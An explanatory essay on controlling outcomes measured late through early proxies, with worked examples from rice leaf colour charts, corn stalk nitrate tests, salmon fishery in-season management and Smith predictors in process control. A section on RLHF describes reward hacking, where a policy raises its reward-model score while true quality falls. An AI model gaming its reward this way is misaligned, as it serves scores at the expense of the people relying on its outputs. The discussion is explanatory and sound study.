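# Steering by early signals when the true outcome is measured late

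## What does it mean to steer by an early signal?

Steering by an early signal means choosing what to do from a measurement available now, when the result that matters will be known only later. Rice farmers across Asia do this with a leaf colour chart, a plastic strip that Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, describes as shaped like a ruler, with four or more panels running from yellowish green to dark green. The farmer compares it with the leaves every 7 to 10 days, four to six times a season, and applies nitrogen fertiliser whenever the leaves are yellower than a threshold panel. *Leaf Colour Chart for Nitrogen Management in Rice* (Sudhalakshmi, Velu and Thiyagarajan, 2025) reviews a version in which the threshold is panel 3 for varieties with light green foliage and panel 4 for the rest, and a typical dose is 35 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The farmer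 wants grain but can weigh it only at harvest, too late to change any of the doses.

A large dose of nitrogen at the start works badly, though it would save farmers from having to check the crop. About a third of the nitrogen that farmers conventionally spread on flooded rice escapes into the air within two weeks, according to Rice Today, and a young crop with too much nitrogen grows leafy, falls over more easily and suffers more from pests and disease.

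The *controller* is whatever chooses actions based on measurements. In the farmer's case it is a person with a chart, but it can also be a written rule or a learning algorithm. The *action*, A, is the dose of nitrogen. The *disturbance*, U, is everything that affects the result but isn't chosen by the controller, such as rain, pests and the nitrogen already in the soil. Yield is the *late outcome*, Y, the quantity the controller is trying to achieve, which is known only after a delay. Leaf colour is the *proxy*, S, a quantity the controller can measure early enough to act on and uses in place of Y. The *lag*, L, is the time between an action and the measurement of the late outcome it affected.

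These parts form a loop. The farmer reads S and chooses A, the dose and the weather change the colour of the leaves, and the farmer reads S again. The dose and the weather also affect the grain yield Y, but this slower feedback reaches the farmer only after L. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, calls a system closed loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle. A farmer who fixes every dose before planting is working in open loop.

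In the closed version that runs through S, which chemical engineers call *inferential control*, a controller uses other, faster measurements to control a quantity that is slow or hard to measure. *A Tutorial on Inferential Control and its Applications* (Joseph, 1999) describes distillation columns in which the plant has to hold the purity of the product steady. The instruments that measure purity are expensive and slow, so the controller works from the temperature inside the column.

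### Late, noisy and wrong

A poor signal can be late (the right quantity, known too late), noisy (right on average, but with scatter) or wrong (a different quantity), and each fault needs a different remedy.

In this invented example, a field will yield 6.0 tonnes per hectare in October, and the farmer wants to know that figure in August. If the measurement is late, the scales will give exactly 6.0, but not until October. In August the farmer has only last year's yield of 5.0, which is off by 1.0, and weighing last year's grain sixteen times gives 5.0 each time. If the signal is noisy, the farmer can cut small sample plots in August and estimate the yield from each, with a typical error of 0.8 in either direction. Averaging n independent samples reduces the typical error to 0.8/√n, which is 0.2 for sixteen samples. If the signal is wrong, a meter converts leaf colour into tonnes using a formula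 that doesn't fit this variety. It shows 6.8 every time, so the average of sixteen readings is still 6.8.

| Fault | Error of one August figure | After averaging sixteen | After waiting until October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Waiting improves a noisy estimate only if the farmer uses the time to take more samples and average them. JCGM, the international committee that standardises measurement terms, makes the same distinction between noise and other error in its vocabulary. Random error is what remains of the measurement error after subtracting the systematic error. It varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and its expected value is generally assumed to be zero.

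Real signals often have several faults at once. With scatter σ and a constant offset b, the mean squared error of the average of n readings is σ²/n + b². If σ and b are both 0.8, the typical error (the square root of that sum) is 1.13 for a single reading, 0.82 for sixteen and 0.80 for a thousand. Averaging more readings reduces the scatter but not the offset, so the averages become more consistent, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

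A constant offset is the mild case. After a harvest or two, the farmer notices that the meter reads 0.8 too high and subtracts 0.8 from each reading. *Recalibration* means correcting the assumed relation between proxy and outcome each time late outcomes arrive, and it works as long as the gap between them stays constant.

The gap is not always constant. For *Diagnosis of Nitrogen Nutrition in Rice Leaves Influenced by Potassium Levels* (2020), Hou, Tränkner and colleagues grew rice in central China for two years under every combination of four nitrogen and four potassium rates, and measured greenness with a meter that passes light through the leaf. More nitrogen made the leaves greener and raised the yield, as the colour chart assumes. More potassium also raised the yield, but it made the leaves paler. Between no potassium and the highest rate, greenness readings fell by 4.3 to 12.5 per cent,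 depending on the year and the nitrogen rate, while potassium raised average grain yields by 6.0 to 13.7 per cent. The greenest plots had the most nitrogen and no potassium, but the best yield came from plots with a third less nitrogen and the most potassium.

A farmer going by leaf colour on the high-potassium plots would therefore have overestimated the crop's need for nitrogen. The meter was working, and the paler leaves did contain less nitrogen, but leaf nitrogen had stopped being a good guide to what the crop lacked. Each plot's figure was already an average of 18 readings, so noise was not the problem. Hou and colleagues offer two explanations (potassium competes with ammonium for uptake, or it makes the leaves grow and so dilutes their nitrogen) but do not choose between them. They worked at one site, with one variety, and took their readings at one growth stage, so the percentages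 may not carry over to other fields. The important result is the reversal of sign, which more sampling would not have removed.

A partial remedy is to compare S with a local standard. *Using Hand-Held Chlorophyll Meters and Canopy Reflectance Sensors for Fertilizer Nitrogen Management* (Ali, 2020) lists variety, growth stage, water, other nutrients, pests and disease among the things that shift a greenness reading. It describes a method in which the farmer gives one strip of the field ample nitrogen, divides the reading for the rest of the field by the strip's reading, and fertilises when the ratio is below 0.95. Suppose the field reads 39 and the strip 40, a ratio of 0.975. If a dry spell lowers both readings by a tenth, the ratio stays the same, but the field's reading falls to 35.1, and a farmer using a fixed threshold of 37 would have fertilised.

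But dividing the field's reading by the strip's cancels only what affects both in equal proportion. In the 2016 results of Hou and colleagues, the highest potassium rate lowered the readings by 12.5 per cent at 90 kg of nitrogen per hectare and by 4.3 per cent at 270 kg. If the 90 kg plots had been the field and the 270 kg plots the strip, potassium alone would have lowered the ratio by about 9 per cent, while on the 2017 figures it would have raised the ratio by about 3 per cent.

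### Delay of effect and delay of measurement

L is the time an action takes to work plus the time it then takes to measure the result. Corn growers in Connecticut can have the lower stalks of their plants tested for leftover nitrate at the end of the season. UConn's *The End-of-Season Cornstalk Test for Excess Nitrogen* explains that results typically go out in late November or December because the laboratory lacks equipment for rapid analysis. Better equipment would shorten the wait for results, but not the time the corn needs to take up its fertiliser.

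Research on learning algorithms divides delay more finely. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of delay in a standard model of step-by-step decisions: observation delay (news of the current state arrives late), action delay (a chosen action takes effect late) and cost delay (the cost of an action arrives late).

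Observation delay and action delay are equivalent for the purpose of choosing an action. Suppose the delay is three days and an action will take effect on Thursday. Under observation delay, the controller decides on Thursday, and the latest state it has seen is Monday's. Under action delay, it must decide on Monday, so the latest state it has seen is again Monday's. In both cases it also knows which actions it has already chosen for the days in between. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policies are therefore identical, provided both versions start from the same information. This holds even for teams of cooperating agents that cannot see one another's plans. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains that the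 delays in observing, deciding and acting can be added together, because only the total matters for the decision.

The controller relies heavily on its memory of its own recent actions, because the signal may not yet show their effects. Suppose a dose takes two weeks to green the leaves and the farmer checks weekly. The leaves are pale, so the farmer applies 35 kg. A week later they are still pale, and a farmer who looks only at the chart applies another 35 kg. The crop ends up with 70 kg when it needed 35. A farmer who remembers the first dose would wait another week for it to take effect before deciding whether to apply more.

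The equivalence does not extend to learning. In experiments by Sintes and colleagues, standard algorithms had more trouble learning under action delay than under observation delay, partly because they credited results to the wrong actions. Sintes and colleagues leave late rewards out of their theory, citing earlier work which found that reward delay mainly hurts performance during the learning phase. Similarly, a rice farmer who already knows how nitrogen and leaf colour relate to yield loses little by weighing the grain late, but one who is still learning this gets only one result per harvest.

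### Within the season and between seasons

A rice farmer using the chart can use a colour reading to change what happens to the crop now in the ground, but a harvest figure only to change the rule for the next crop. Over ten seasons the farmer collects 40 to 60 colour readings and ten harvest figures, so corrections to A are much more frequent than corrections to the threshold. Salmon fisheries work the same way. According to NCEAS, an ecological research centre in California, managers adjust fishing during the run using the latest counts and judge success by indicators compiled afterwards.

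Some errors, such as giving corn too much nitrogen, cannot be seen during the growing season. Fiorellino (2026), in *Dialing in your corn nitrogen program with corn stalk nitrate test*, accepts greenness as a sign that a crop has had too little nitrogen, but points out that it cannot reveal too much, because the leaves look the same past a certain dose. The stalk test can reveal the excess, because nitrate the plant did not need collects at the base of the stalk. However, Fiorellino calls it a "post-mortem" test, because the sample can only be taken when it is too late to help that crop.

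Without such a check, the mistake can continue for years. UConn's advisers attribute over-fertilising to this lack of visible symptoms. When Connecticut growers tested their soil in June 1994, 62 per cent of the fields needed no more fertiliser, and a quarter held more than twice the nitrate needed for the highest yield.

The late measurement is also noisy. UConn considers 250 to 2,000 parts per million of stalk nitrate optimal, but at the same fertiliser rate, a wet year lowers the reading and a dry year raises it. A single reading therefore mixes the effects of A and U, and both UConn and Fiorellino advise testing over several years. Averaging the readings is the right way to reduce this noise, but each new one takes a season.

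### The same loop in machine learning

In machine learning, the farmer's rule for reading the chart corresponds to a *policy*, which the glossary of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the strategy or rule an agent follows to decide which action to take in a given state. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. For a language model, A is the response it writes.

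Nobody has a formula that scores how good a response is, and asking people to score every response in training would cost too much. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples. Next they train a *reward model*, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes as a language model that learns to match people's choices between pairs of responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores.

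*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the formula usually used to turn choices into scores. The probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 0 is 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₀)), where R₁ and R₀ are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses. Equal scores give even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

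The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, the score a system is trained on. The *true reward* is the score its designers would give if they knew all the consequences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the method's premise that, if the proxy is good, raising the expected proxy reward should also raise the expected true reward. That paper and much of the technical literature define true reward as what people prefer. The definition used here is stricter because a person can sincerely prefer a piece of advice on Monday and regret it by Friday. Even a reward model that copied its raters perfectly could therefore be only an early signal.

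This loop can have all the same faults as the rice field. Raters disagree, but that is noise, which more comparisons will average out. The reward model also scores some kinds of response wrongly, and more comparisons of other kinds will not fix that. The consequences of the advice come late, so developers train on a rating, which is a different quantity.

Optimisation makes the difference matter more. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes proxy reward rising while true quality falls, with the gap widening as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*: a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. A mild form occurs in corn growing. Dark green plants are usually well fed, so many growers fertilise to keep the leaves dark late in the season,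 but UConn notes that corn given the most profitable dose of fertiliser tends to lose its deep green by then.

According to Joseph, this kind of control works in a simple linear system when the action and the disturbance each affect S and Y in a similar way. Suppose S and Y both have a target of 10, and one unit of A raises each of them by 1. A disturbance lowers both by 2. The controller measures S at 8 and adds 2 units of A, and S and Y both return to 10. Now suppose the disturbance lowers S by 2 but raises Y by 1, much as potassium did to the rice. The controller again measures S at 8 and adds 2 units of A. S returns to 10, but Y rises to 13, further from its target than the 11 it would have been without the action. The controller cannot distinguish these situations from S alone, so it needs some other basis for judging when acting on S will bring Y to its target.

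## How does a fishery manager hit a target counted only after the season?

Salmon return from the sea to their home rivers to spawn, and fishing boats wait for them near the river mouths. A manager has to let enough fish through to produce the next generation while letting the fleet catch the rest. The action, A, is opening or closing the fishery. The late outcome, Y, is the *escapement*, the number of salmon that escape the fishery and reach the spawning grounds. The manager learns the final escapement only after the season ends.

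The manager sees fish arriving, but a count means little without some idea of how many to expect and when. Walters and Buckingham (1975), in *A Control System for Intraseason Salmon Management*, worked out how to combine counts with expectations for the Skeena River in British Columbia. At the end of each week, the manager there announced how many days the fleet could fish the following week. Walters and Buckingham proposed replacing this system, which they called intuitive, with a calculation repeated every week.

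### From a forecast to days open

The calculation starts with a preseason forecast, F, of the *run*, all the fish trying to enter the river, including those the fleet will catch. One forecast for Skeena sockeye salmon used river flow and counts of young fish leaving for the sea. Its error had a variance, V_F, of 2.24 × 10¹¹, so about two thirds of forecasts should fall within roughly 470,000 fish of the actual run.

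Once the season begins, the manager can make a second estimate from the proxy, S, which is the catch plus the escapement to date. If p is the average proportion of the run that has arrived by that date in past years, then

in-season estimate = S / p

The overall estimate of the run, N, is a weighted average of the two:

N = w × F + (1 − w) × S/p

Walters and Buckingham choose the weight w that gives N the smallest variance. Let V_S be the variance of the in-season estimate. If the two errors are independent, the variance of N is w²V_F + (1 − w)²V_S, which is smallest when

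w = V_S / (V_F + V_S)

Early in the season, V_S is very large, so w is close to 1 and the manager relies on the forecast. As fish arrive, V_S shrinks, w falls, and the manager relies more on the count.

In their example, the forecast was 1.8 million sockeye, and 150,000 have arrived by 5 July. Usually 10 per cent of the run has arrived by that date, so the in-season estimate is 150,000/0.10 = 1.5 million. The forecast's weight is about 0.7, so the combined estimate is N = 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.71 million. With the V_F given above, a weight of 0.7 implies a typical error of about 720,000 in the in-season estimate and about 400,000 in the combined one, which is only a little smaller than the forecast's own error.

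The example stops there, but the other formulas carry it on to a decision. Suppose the manager wants the fleet to take half the run, a target that Walters and Buckingham use as an illustration. Suppose also (this figure is assumed) that the fleet has already caught 50,000 of the 150,000 fish. The target rate for the coming week, h, is the catch still wanted divided by the fish still to come:

h = (desired catch − catch to date) / (N − S) = (855,000 − 50,000) / (1,710,000 − 150,000) = 0.52

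To turn a catch rate into days, Walters and Buckingham use a curve fitted loosely to the 1971–73 seasons:

h = 1 − e^(−cBd), and therefore d = −ln(1 − h) / (cB)

Here d is the number of days open, B is the number of boats fishing on each open day, and c, the catchability, is roughly the proportion of the fish that one boat takes in a day. The curve flattens because each extra boat or day takes from the fish the others have left. On the Skeena, c was about 0.0008. With an assumed 300 boats, d = 0.726/(0.0008 × 300) = 3.0, so the manager opens the fishery for three days. A week later, the manager repeats the calculation with a new S, p and weight.

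The number of fishing days to allow depends on B, the number of boats, which the manager doesn't choose. With 100 boats the formula gives nine days a week, which is impossible. Walters and Buckingham allow six days in such cases, and with that much fishing the fleet would take only 38 per cent of the fish. They therefore predict B as well. Skeena fishermen seemed to decide whether to go out based partly on the previous week's catches and partly on the same week a year earlier. In 1972 the run was late, but fishing effort began to rise at the usual time.

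Pink salmon enter the Skeena while the sockeye are still running, and the nets catch both. Walters and Buckingham could devise a catch rate for each week that suited both species, but they would have had to redo a large optimisation every week. They preferred to manage for sockeye until about 30 July and for pinks afterwards, setting aside part of the sockeye target in advance for the sockeye that the fleet would catch during the pink weeks.

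### A small run or a late one

A low count early in the season can mean that few fish are coming or that they are coming late, as NCEAS's *A brief primer on salmon fisheries and harvest data* points out. If only 5 per cent of the Skeena run had passed by 5 July, instead of the usual 10, the same 150,000 fish would imply a run of 3 million. The manager would still calculate 1.71 million, because p is an average over past years. Walters and Buckingham found no simple way to predict whether a given year's run would be early or late.

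The Alaska Department of Fish and Game (2026) faced a similar range on the Kuskokwim River. By 29 June 2026 its sonar had counted 69,775 chum salmon, and the timing of past runs suggested that between 7 and 14 per cent of the run had passed. Dividing the count by those proportions gives a final count of about 500,000 to 1 million.

The uncertainty shrinks as the season goes on because the estimate involves dividing by p, which grows. The typical error of the in-season estimate, as a fraction of the run, is roughly the year-to-year spread in p divided by p, though Walters and Buckingham use a more exact second-order version. If the spread is 5 percentage points when p is 10 per cent, the error is half the run. Even if the spread has grown to 10 points by the time p reaches 50 per cent, the error falls to a fifth of the run. On the Skeena, Walters and Buckingham judged the in-season estimates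 "quite unreliable until over half of the run is past", by which time much of the catch has been decided.

Part of S arrives late, because staff count the Skeena escapement at the spawning grounds, at least a week after the fish have passed the fleet. A manager who divides last week's escapement by this week's p will underestimate the run. Using last week's p avoids that mistake but gives an estimate for an earlier date, when estimates were less reliable. Test fishing gives a quicker figure for escapement, but it has its own error, which Walters and Buckingham left for later work to include in V_S.

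The harm from a wrong run estimate depends on the kind of target. The table continues the example, with the same 150,000 fish seen, 50,000 caught and 300 boats. It compares a target of catching half the run with a target of 855,000 spawners. The two targets allow the same catch if the run is 1.71 million.

| Actual run | Share passed by 5 July | Days open to catch half the run | Days open to leave 855,000 spawners |
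|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 15% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1.71 million | 9% | 3 | 3 |
| 3.0 million | 5% | 3 | 5.5 |

When a manager aims for a set proportion of the run, a larger run raises both the desired catch and the number of remaining fish, so the catch rate hardly changes. But a manager aiming for a fixed number of spawners has to know the size of the run. If the run was really 1 million fish and the manager kept catching 52 per cent of it every week, only about 510,000 would spawn.

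Walters and Buckingham got a similar result when they simulated the control system over 500-year sequences with random errors in the forecast, run timing, fishing effort and catchability. The usual strategies, which were close to a fixed escapement, missed their targets more often than a simpler strategy that set a catch rate for each stock size. Walters and Buckingham gave a different explanation for this. The fixed-escapement strategies kept stocks smaller on average, and when fish were scarce the boats fished only in the few peak weeks, so the manager had fewer chances to correct an error. For the same reason, the simulated fleet almost always took too large a share of small runs of pink salmon, and issuing more licences did not help.

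Even a perfect preseason forecast improved the simulated manager's control surprisingly little. The remaining errors came from timing, effort and catchability, mostly late in the season, when counts had already made up for a poor forecast. The whole system missed its overall targets by about as much as real managers had between 1955 and 1974, though it kept catch rates steadier within a season. These results come from a model built on one river's data, and forecasts could still matter a lot where nobody can count the fish in time.

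### Bristol Bay and the Yukon

In Bristol Bay, Alaska, which has the world's largest commercial sockeye fishery, managers aim for a range of escapements in each river and mostly open fishing by emergency order. NCEAS describes the chart such managers use, which has two curves showing how many fish should have passed by each date for the season to end at the bottom or top of the range. If the count is below the lower curve, the manager closes times and areas to fishing. If it is above the upper curve, the manager opens more.

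The Egegik River's target range, for example, is 800,000 to 2 million fish. If 40 per cent of its escapement normally passes by 30 June (an assumed figure), the curves would stand at 320,000 and 800,000 on that date. KDLG's *Bristol Bay Fisheries Report* (2026) gives the actual count at the end of 30 June 2026 as 639,666. That is between the curves, so a manager following the chart would have made no change.

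Bristol Bay's managers also get earlier signals than the Skeena's manager did. *2025 Bristol Bay Area Annual Management Report* (Vega, Elison and colleagues, 2026) describes a test fishery off Port Moller, 150 to 200 miles southwest of the fishing districts, whose nets sample the run 6 to 9 days before it arrives. Since 2021 a laboratory on one of the boats has used genetics to identify which rivers the fish are heading for, usually within three days, so managers can prepare for a surge of fish bound for Egegik before it gets there. They combine the test fishery results with the forecast, the ages of the fish, early catches and counts from towers and sonar. Vega and colleagues give no formula for weighting these signals and warn that any one of them may be misleading.

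Managers with this much information can cope with a sizeable forecast error. The 2025 run was 56.8 million sockeye against a forecast of 49.8 million, and every river with a sockeye goal met or exceeded that goal. Exceeding a goal is still a kind of miss, because the fleet could have caught the extra fish.

Run timing was still hard to judge in 2026, and a difference of three days matters because most of the fish arrive within two or three weeks. After a very large Port Moller catch on 27 June, the Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute reported in *2026 Salmon Harvest Update 3* (2026) that an early peak was becoming less likely. By 1 July a university team expected an early run and had raised its forecast to 47.6 million fish, from the 41.5 million that National Fisherman (2026) reported in May. The run came about three days early and finished just above the state's forecast of 44 million, according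 to KDLG's *Bristol Bay comes off decade of historic runs* (2026).

Information from outside the count can help separate a run's timing from its size. Curry Cunningham, one of the university forecasters, told KDLG that Bristol Bay sockeye tend to arrive earlier in years with more sea ice in May. The Alaska Ocean Observing System's *2026 Yukon River Chinook Run Timing Forecast* (2026) predicts arrival dates separately from run size. Its model was weaker than those of earlier years because the sea-temperature and ice data it normally uses had been discontinued.

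A manager can't always act on a good estimate. In Bristol Bay's Nushagak District, managers delayed the 2026 sockeye opening until 27 June to protect king (Chinook) salmon, which arrive earlier and have been scarce. The sockeye came early that year, so many swam upriver before the boats could fish. By late July the fleet had caught about 9 million sockeye, well below the forecast catch of nearly 14 million. The delay accounts for only part of this shortfall, because the run was also several million fish smaller than forecast. The king count still reached only about 35,000, below the minimum of 55,000.

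A more sophisticated estimate doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. Catalano and Jones (2014), in *A Simulation-Based Evaluation of In-Season Management Tactics for Anadromous Fisheries*, simulated the Yukon River's fall chum salmon fishery and compared two ways of projecting the run. One was a Bayesian method (Walters and Buckingham's weighting is the simplest case) that updated a range of possible run sizes as data arrived. The other used only the preseason forecast until the date when a quarter of the run has passed in an average year. The two performed about equally well.

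Catalano and Jones also varied the risk of missing the escapement goal that the manager would accept. With a cautious manager, the average subsistence harvest fell from 97,000 fish to 88,000, and the probability of missing the goals in four of the five most recent years fell from 0.04 to 0.01. Caution helped more when the forecast was close to the level at which all fishing stops. Otherwise, random variation in the fish and the fishery obscured most of the difference, and the choice of escapement goal mattered more than either the projection method or the tolerance for risk.

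### When the forecast has to stand alone

In the ocean off California, Oregon and Washington, boats catch Chinook and coho salmon from many rivers together, over a long coast and a long season, so managers can learn little about any one river's run from a good week's fishing. Further inshore, managers in this region often can't use test fishing either because, according to the NCEAS primer, the test nets would kill more fish from the weakest stocks than the rules allow. The preseason forecast then largely determines the season's catch rate, and any bias in it goes uncorrected until the next year.

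Satterthwaite and Shelton measured this bias in *Methods for assessing and responding to bias and uncertainty*, a manuscript filed with the Pacific Fishery Management Council in September 2026. Their records run to 2021 at the latest. They compared each year's forecast with the postseason estimate and found that forecasts were too high more often than too low for 11 of 19 Chinook stocks and 14 of 17 coho stocks. Overestimates were more frequent and proportionally larger when fish were scarce, which is when overfishing does the most harm. For Sacramento River fall Chinook, forecasts were too high in nine of the eleven years with fewer than 500,000 fish. They suspect that some of this is unavoidable, since a forecast for a tiny run has little room to be too low.

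The proposed remedy has two parts. A bias correction multiplies the forecast by the median ratio of actual to forecast abundance in earlier years, and a buffer then lowers it further, so that the chance of its being too high falls below half. For Sacramento fall Chinook, the median ratio is 0.89, so a forecast of 300,000 becomes 267,000. The ratios have a standard deviation of 0.49 on a natural logarithmic scale. For a 40 per cent chance of being too high, the buffer multiplies 267,000 by e^(−0.253 × 0.49), or 0.88, which gives about 236,000.

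Estimating the correction takes a long time, because each season adds only one ratio. If the true median ratio is 0.80 and the scatter is typical, an 80 per cent confidence interval needs at least nine years of data to exclude 1, and a 95 per cent interval needs at least 19. A correction based on fewer years can shift the forecast in the wrong direction. The forecast for Tulalip Hatchery Chinook in Washington was usually too low over its first ten years. In later years it was too high by an average of 131 per cent, and applying the correction learned from past years raised that average to 200 per cent.

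Some form of buffer, with or without a bias correction, brought the mean percentage error closest to zero for 29 of 32 stocks. However, this measure penalises forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. On a measure that treats both equally, the unadjusted forecast was best for six stocks.

Satterthwaite and Shelton then recalculated the 2014–2021 seasons for Sacramento fall Chinook, which had officially been overfished for three of those years. A bias correction alone would have cut this to two years. Adding a buffer that left a 33 per cent chance of the forecast being too high would have avoided overfished status altogether, but would have reduced the average annual catch from about 197,000 fish to 157,000. They ignored the extra young that more spawners would produce, so they probably overestimated how much the buffers would reduce the catch. Another problem, besides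 the forecast, was that the fleet took a larger share of the stock than planners had expected in every one of those seasons.

### Between seasons

Once the season ends, managers add up the catch and the escapement, work out the ages of the fish, and revise the assumptions behind next year's decisions. Chemical plants likewise recalibrate when laboratory results arrive, but they don't wait a year for each one. Walters and Buckingham recommended revising the catchability c every year, since better nets would raise it.

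Forecasters also revise their models, choosing one for each river and age group partly by its errors over the last three and five years, according to the Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *2026 Bristol Bay Sockeye Salmon Forecast* (2025). Bristol Bay forecasts have still been too low by an average of 14 per cent since 2006, the opposite of the usual error further south. Forecasts for the Kvichak have averaged 36 per cent too low and those for Egegik 5 per cent too high, so raising every river's forecast to correct the bay's average would make Egegik's worse.

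The final count can be wrong as well as late. The Nushagak sonar must distinguish kings from sockeye, and Vega and colleagues think that record sockeye runs have probably made it undercount kings relative to the years on which the goal is based. If so, managers are restricting fishing partly because of a measurement error. But aerial surveys and catches also show the kings declining, so the error can't explain the whole shortfall.

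Managers revise the escapement targets more slowly. *Review of salmon escapement goals in Bristol Bay, Alaska, 2025* (Erickson, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) covers the goals for the whole area. Escapement is also a proxy for a still later outcome, the size of the future runs it will produce. Most Bristol Bay sockeye return four to six years after their parents spawned, and more spawners do not always produce more offspring. The Naknek River had record escapements from 2019 to 2021, and in 2026 its run was the smallest since 1998. Travis Elison, the biologist who manages the district, told KDLG that the large escapements were the likely cause, because too many young fish had competed for food in the lakes.

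## How do engineers control a quantity whose measurement arrives late?

The lag L is much shorter in a chemical plant than in a fishery. In a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, Y is the purity of the product, and much of L is the time an analyser takes to measure it. *Multivariable Inferential Feedback Control of Distillation Compositions Using Dynamic Principal Component Regression* (Ahmed and Zhang, 2003) gives this time as 10 to 20 minutes for typical instruments. Even this short lag matters, because a controller that waits for Y must make small corrections to avoid overshooting.

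### Why waiting for Y limits control

Let x(t) be the error in Y at step t, meaning its distance from the target. At each step the controller corrects a fraction k of the latest error it has measured, which is L steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−L)

With no lag, k = 1 removes any error in one step, but with a lag of one step it makes the error oscillate forever. Suppose an error of 1 appears at step 0. The controller receives that measurement at step 1 and subtracts 1, so the error at step 2 is 0. But at step 2 the latest measurement is from step 1, before the correction took effect, so the controller subtracts another 1. The error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats.

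Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, found the limit on k while working on population biology. Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, restate it in the form used here. The error dies away only if k is positive and

k < 2 sin(π / (2(2L + 1)))

This result comes from trying a solution x(t) = λ^t, where λ can be a complex number. Substituting it into the equation gives k = λ^L (1 − λ). The error fades if every λ that satisfies this has a size below 1, and grows if any has a size above 1. At the limit, the largest λ has a size of exactly 1, so λ = e^(iω), an oscillation that advances by an angle ω at each step. The size of 1 − λ is then 2 sin(ω/2), which must equal k. Since k is a positive real number, the angles of λ^L and 1 − λ must also cancel, which first happens at ω = π/(2L + 1). *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ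 = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) proves the remaining step, that no λ reaches size 1 at any smaller k.

| Lag L (steps) | k must be below | Length of one swing at the limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 82 |

A useful controller has to stay well below these limits, because near them the error swings for a long time before it settles. With a lag of ten steps, the largest k that reduces the error without overshoot is about 0.035, and an error of 1 then takes 25 steps to halve. Real processes are more complicated than this equation, so their limits differ, but a longer lag still requires gentler corrections.

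### Predicting the effect of one's own actions

The controller in the example corrected the same error twice, like the farmer who applied a second dose before the first had greened the leaves. In 1957 O. J. M. Smith proposed adding a model of the process to the controller, to account for corrections whose effects have not yet been measured. Engineers call this design the *Smith predictor*.

MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* uses the example of a shower whose temperature responds late to the knob. The controller uses a model of the shower to make two predictions. The first ignores the delay and gives the temperature that the current knob setting will eventually produce. The second includes the delay and gives the temperature the water should be now. The controller acts on the first prediction plus a correction, the measured temperature minus the second prediction. If the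 model is right and nothing disturbs the water, the correction is zero, and the controller can work as quickly as if there were no delay.

Suppose the water needs to be 6°C warmer, and according to the model each notch of the knob adds 2°C after 20 seconds. The controller turns the knob three notches and then leaves it alone, because the first prediction is already on target. The warmer water arrives 20 seconds later.

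If each notch really adds 3°C, the water comes out 3°C too hot. The controller measures a gap of 3°C between the water and the prediction, and turns the knob back to 1.5 notches. The water is then 1.5°C too cold, and the error keeps halving and changing sign every 20 seconds. If each notch adds 4°C, the water swings between 6°C too hot and 6°C too cold forever, and at more than 4°C per notch the swings grow. If each notch adds only 1°C, the water is 3°C too cold, then 1.5°C too cold, without swinging.

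In general, if g is the real effect of a notch and m is the modelled effect, each delay multiplies the error by 1 − g/m. Control Global's *Killing Model-Based Control Dead Time* describes the same patterns in terms of the loop gain, here g/m. The error shrinks in steps if the loop gain is below 1. Above 1, the error cycles with a period of two delays and fades only if the loop gain is less than 2.

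An error in the modelled delay can do more damage. If the warm water takes 30 seconds to arrive instead of the modelled 20, then between seconds 20 and 30 the controller measures none of the 6°C rise that the model predicts. It responds as if something had cooled the water by 6°C, and turns the knob another three notches. At second 50 the water is 6°C too hot, and the swings then grow. Filtering the correction helps by slowing the response to a brief gap between prediction and measurement, but Control Global points out that filtering also adds to the delay.

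*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) gives a more general test for linear systems with constant delays and a stable process. The test multiplies the difference between the real process and the model by the controller's response to that difference. If the result is small enough at every frequency, the loop is stable, but some loops that fail the test are also stable. In the shower, with the delay modelled correctly, passing the test requires the error in the modelled effect to be smaller than the modelled effect itself. For an error in the delay, the test depends on how strongly the controller responds at each frequency, so a slower controller can tolerate a larger error.

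This sensitivity has led some engineers to doubt whether the predictor is worth using. In *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, Grimholt and Skogestad compared it with PI and PID controllers, which are standard in industry. A PI controller responds to the current error and its accumulated total, and a PID controller also responds to the error's rate of change. When every controller had to be equally robust by one common measure, the predictor gave only a small improvement even for a pure delay process, and a PID controller was generally better for other simple processes. The predictor was also much more sensitive to errors in the delay.

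*Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* notes that Smith designed the scheme for constant delays, so it may work less well when the delay varies a lot. According to *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022), the standard version also cannot stabilise an unstable process, where errors grow if nobody acts. *Control of dead-time process* (Normey-Rico, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reviews later designs that can, including some for processes with several inputs and outputs.

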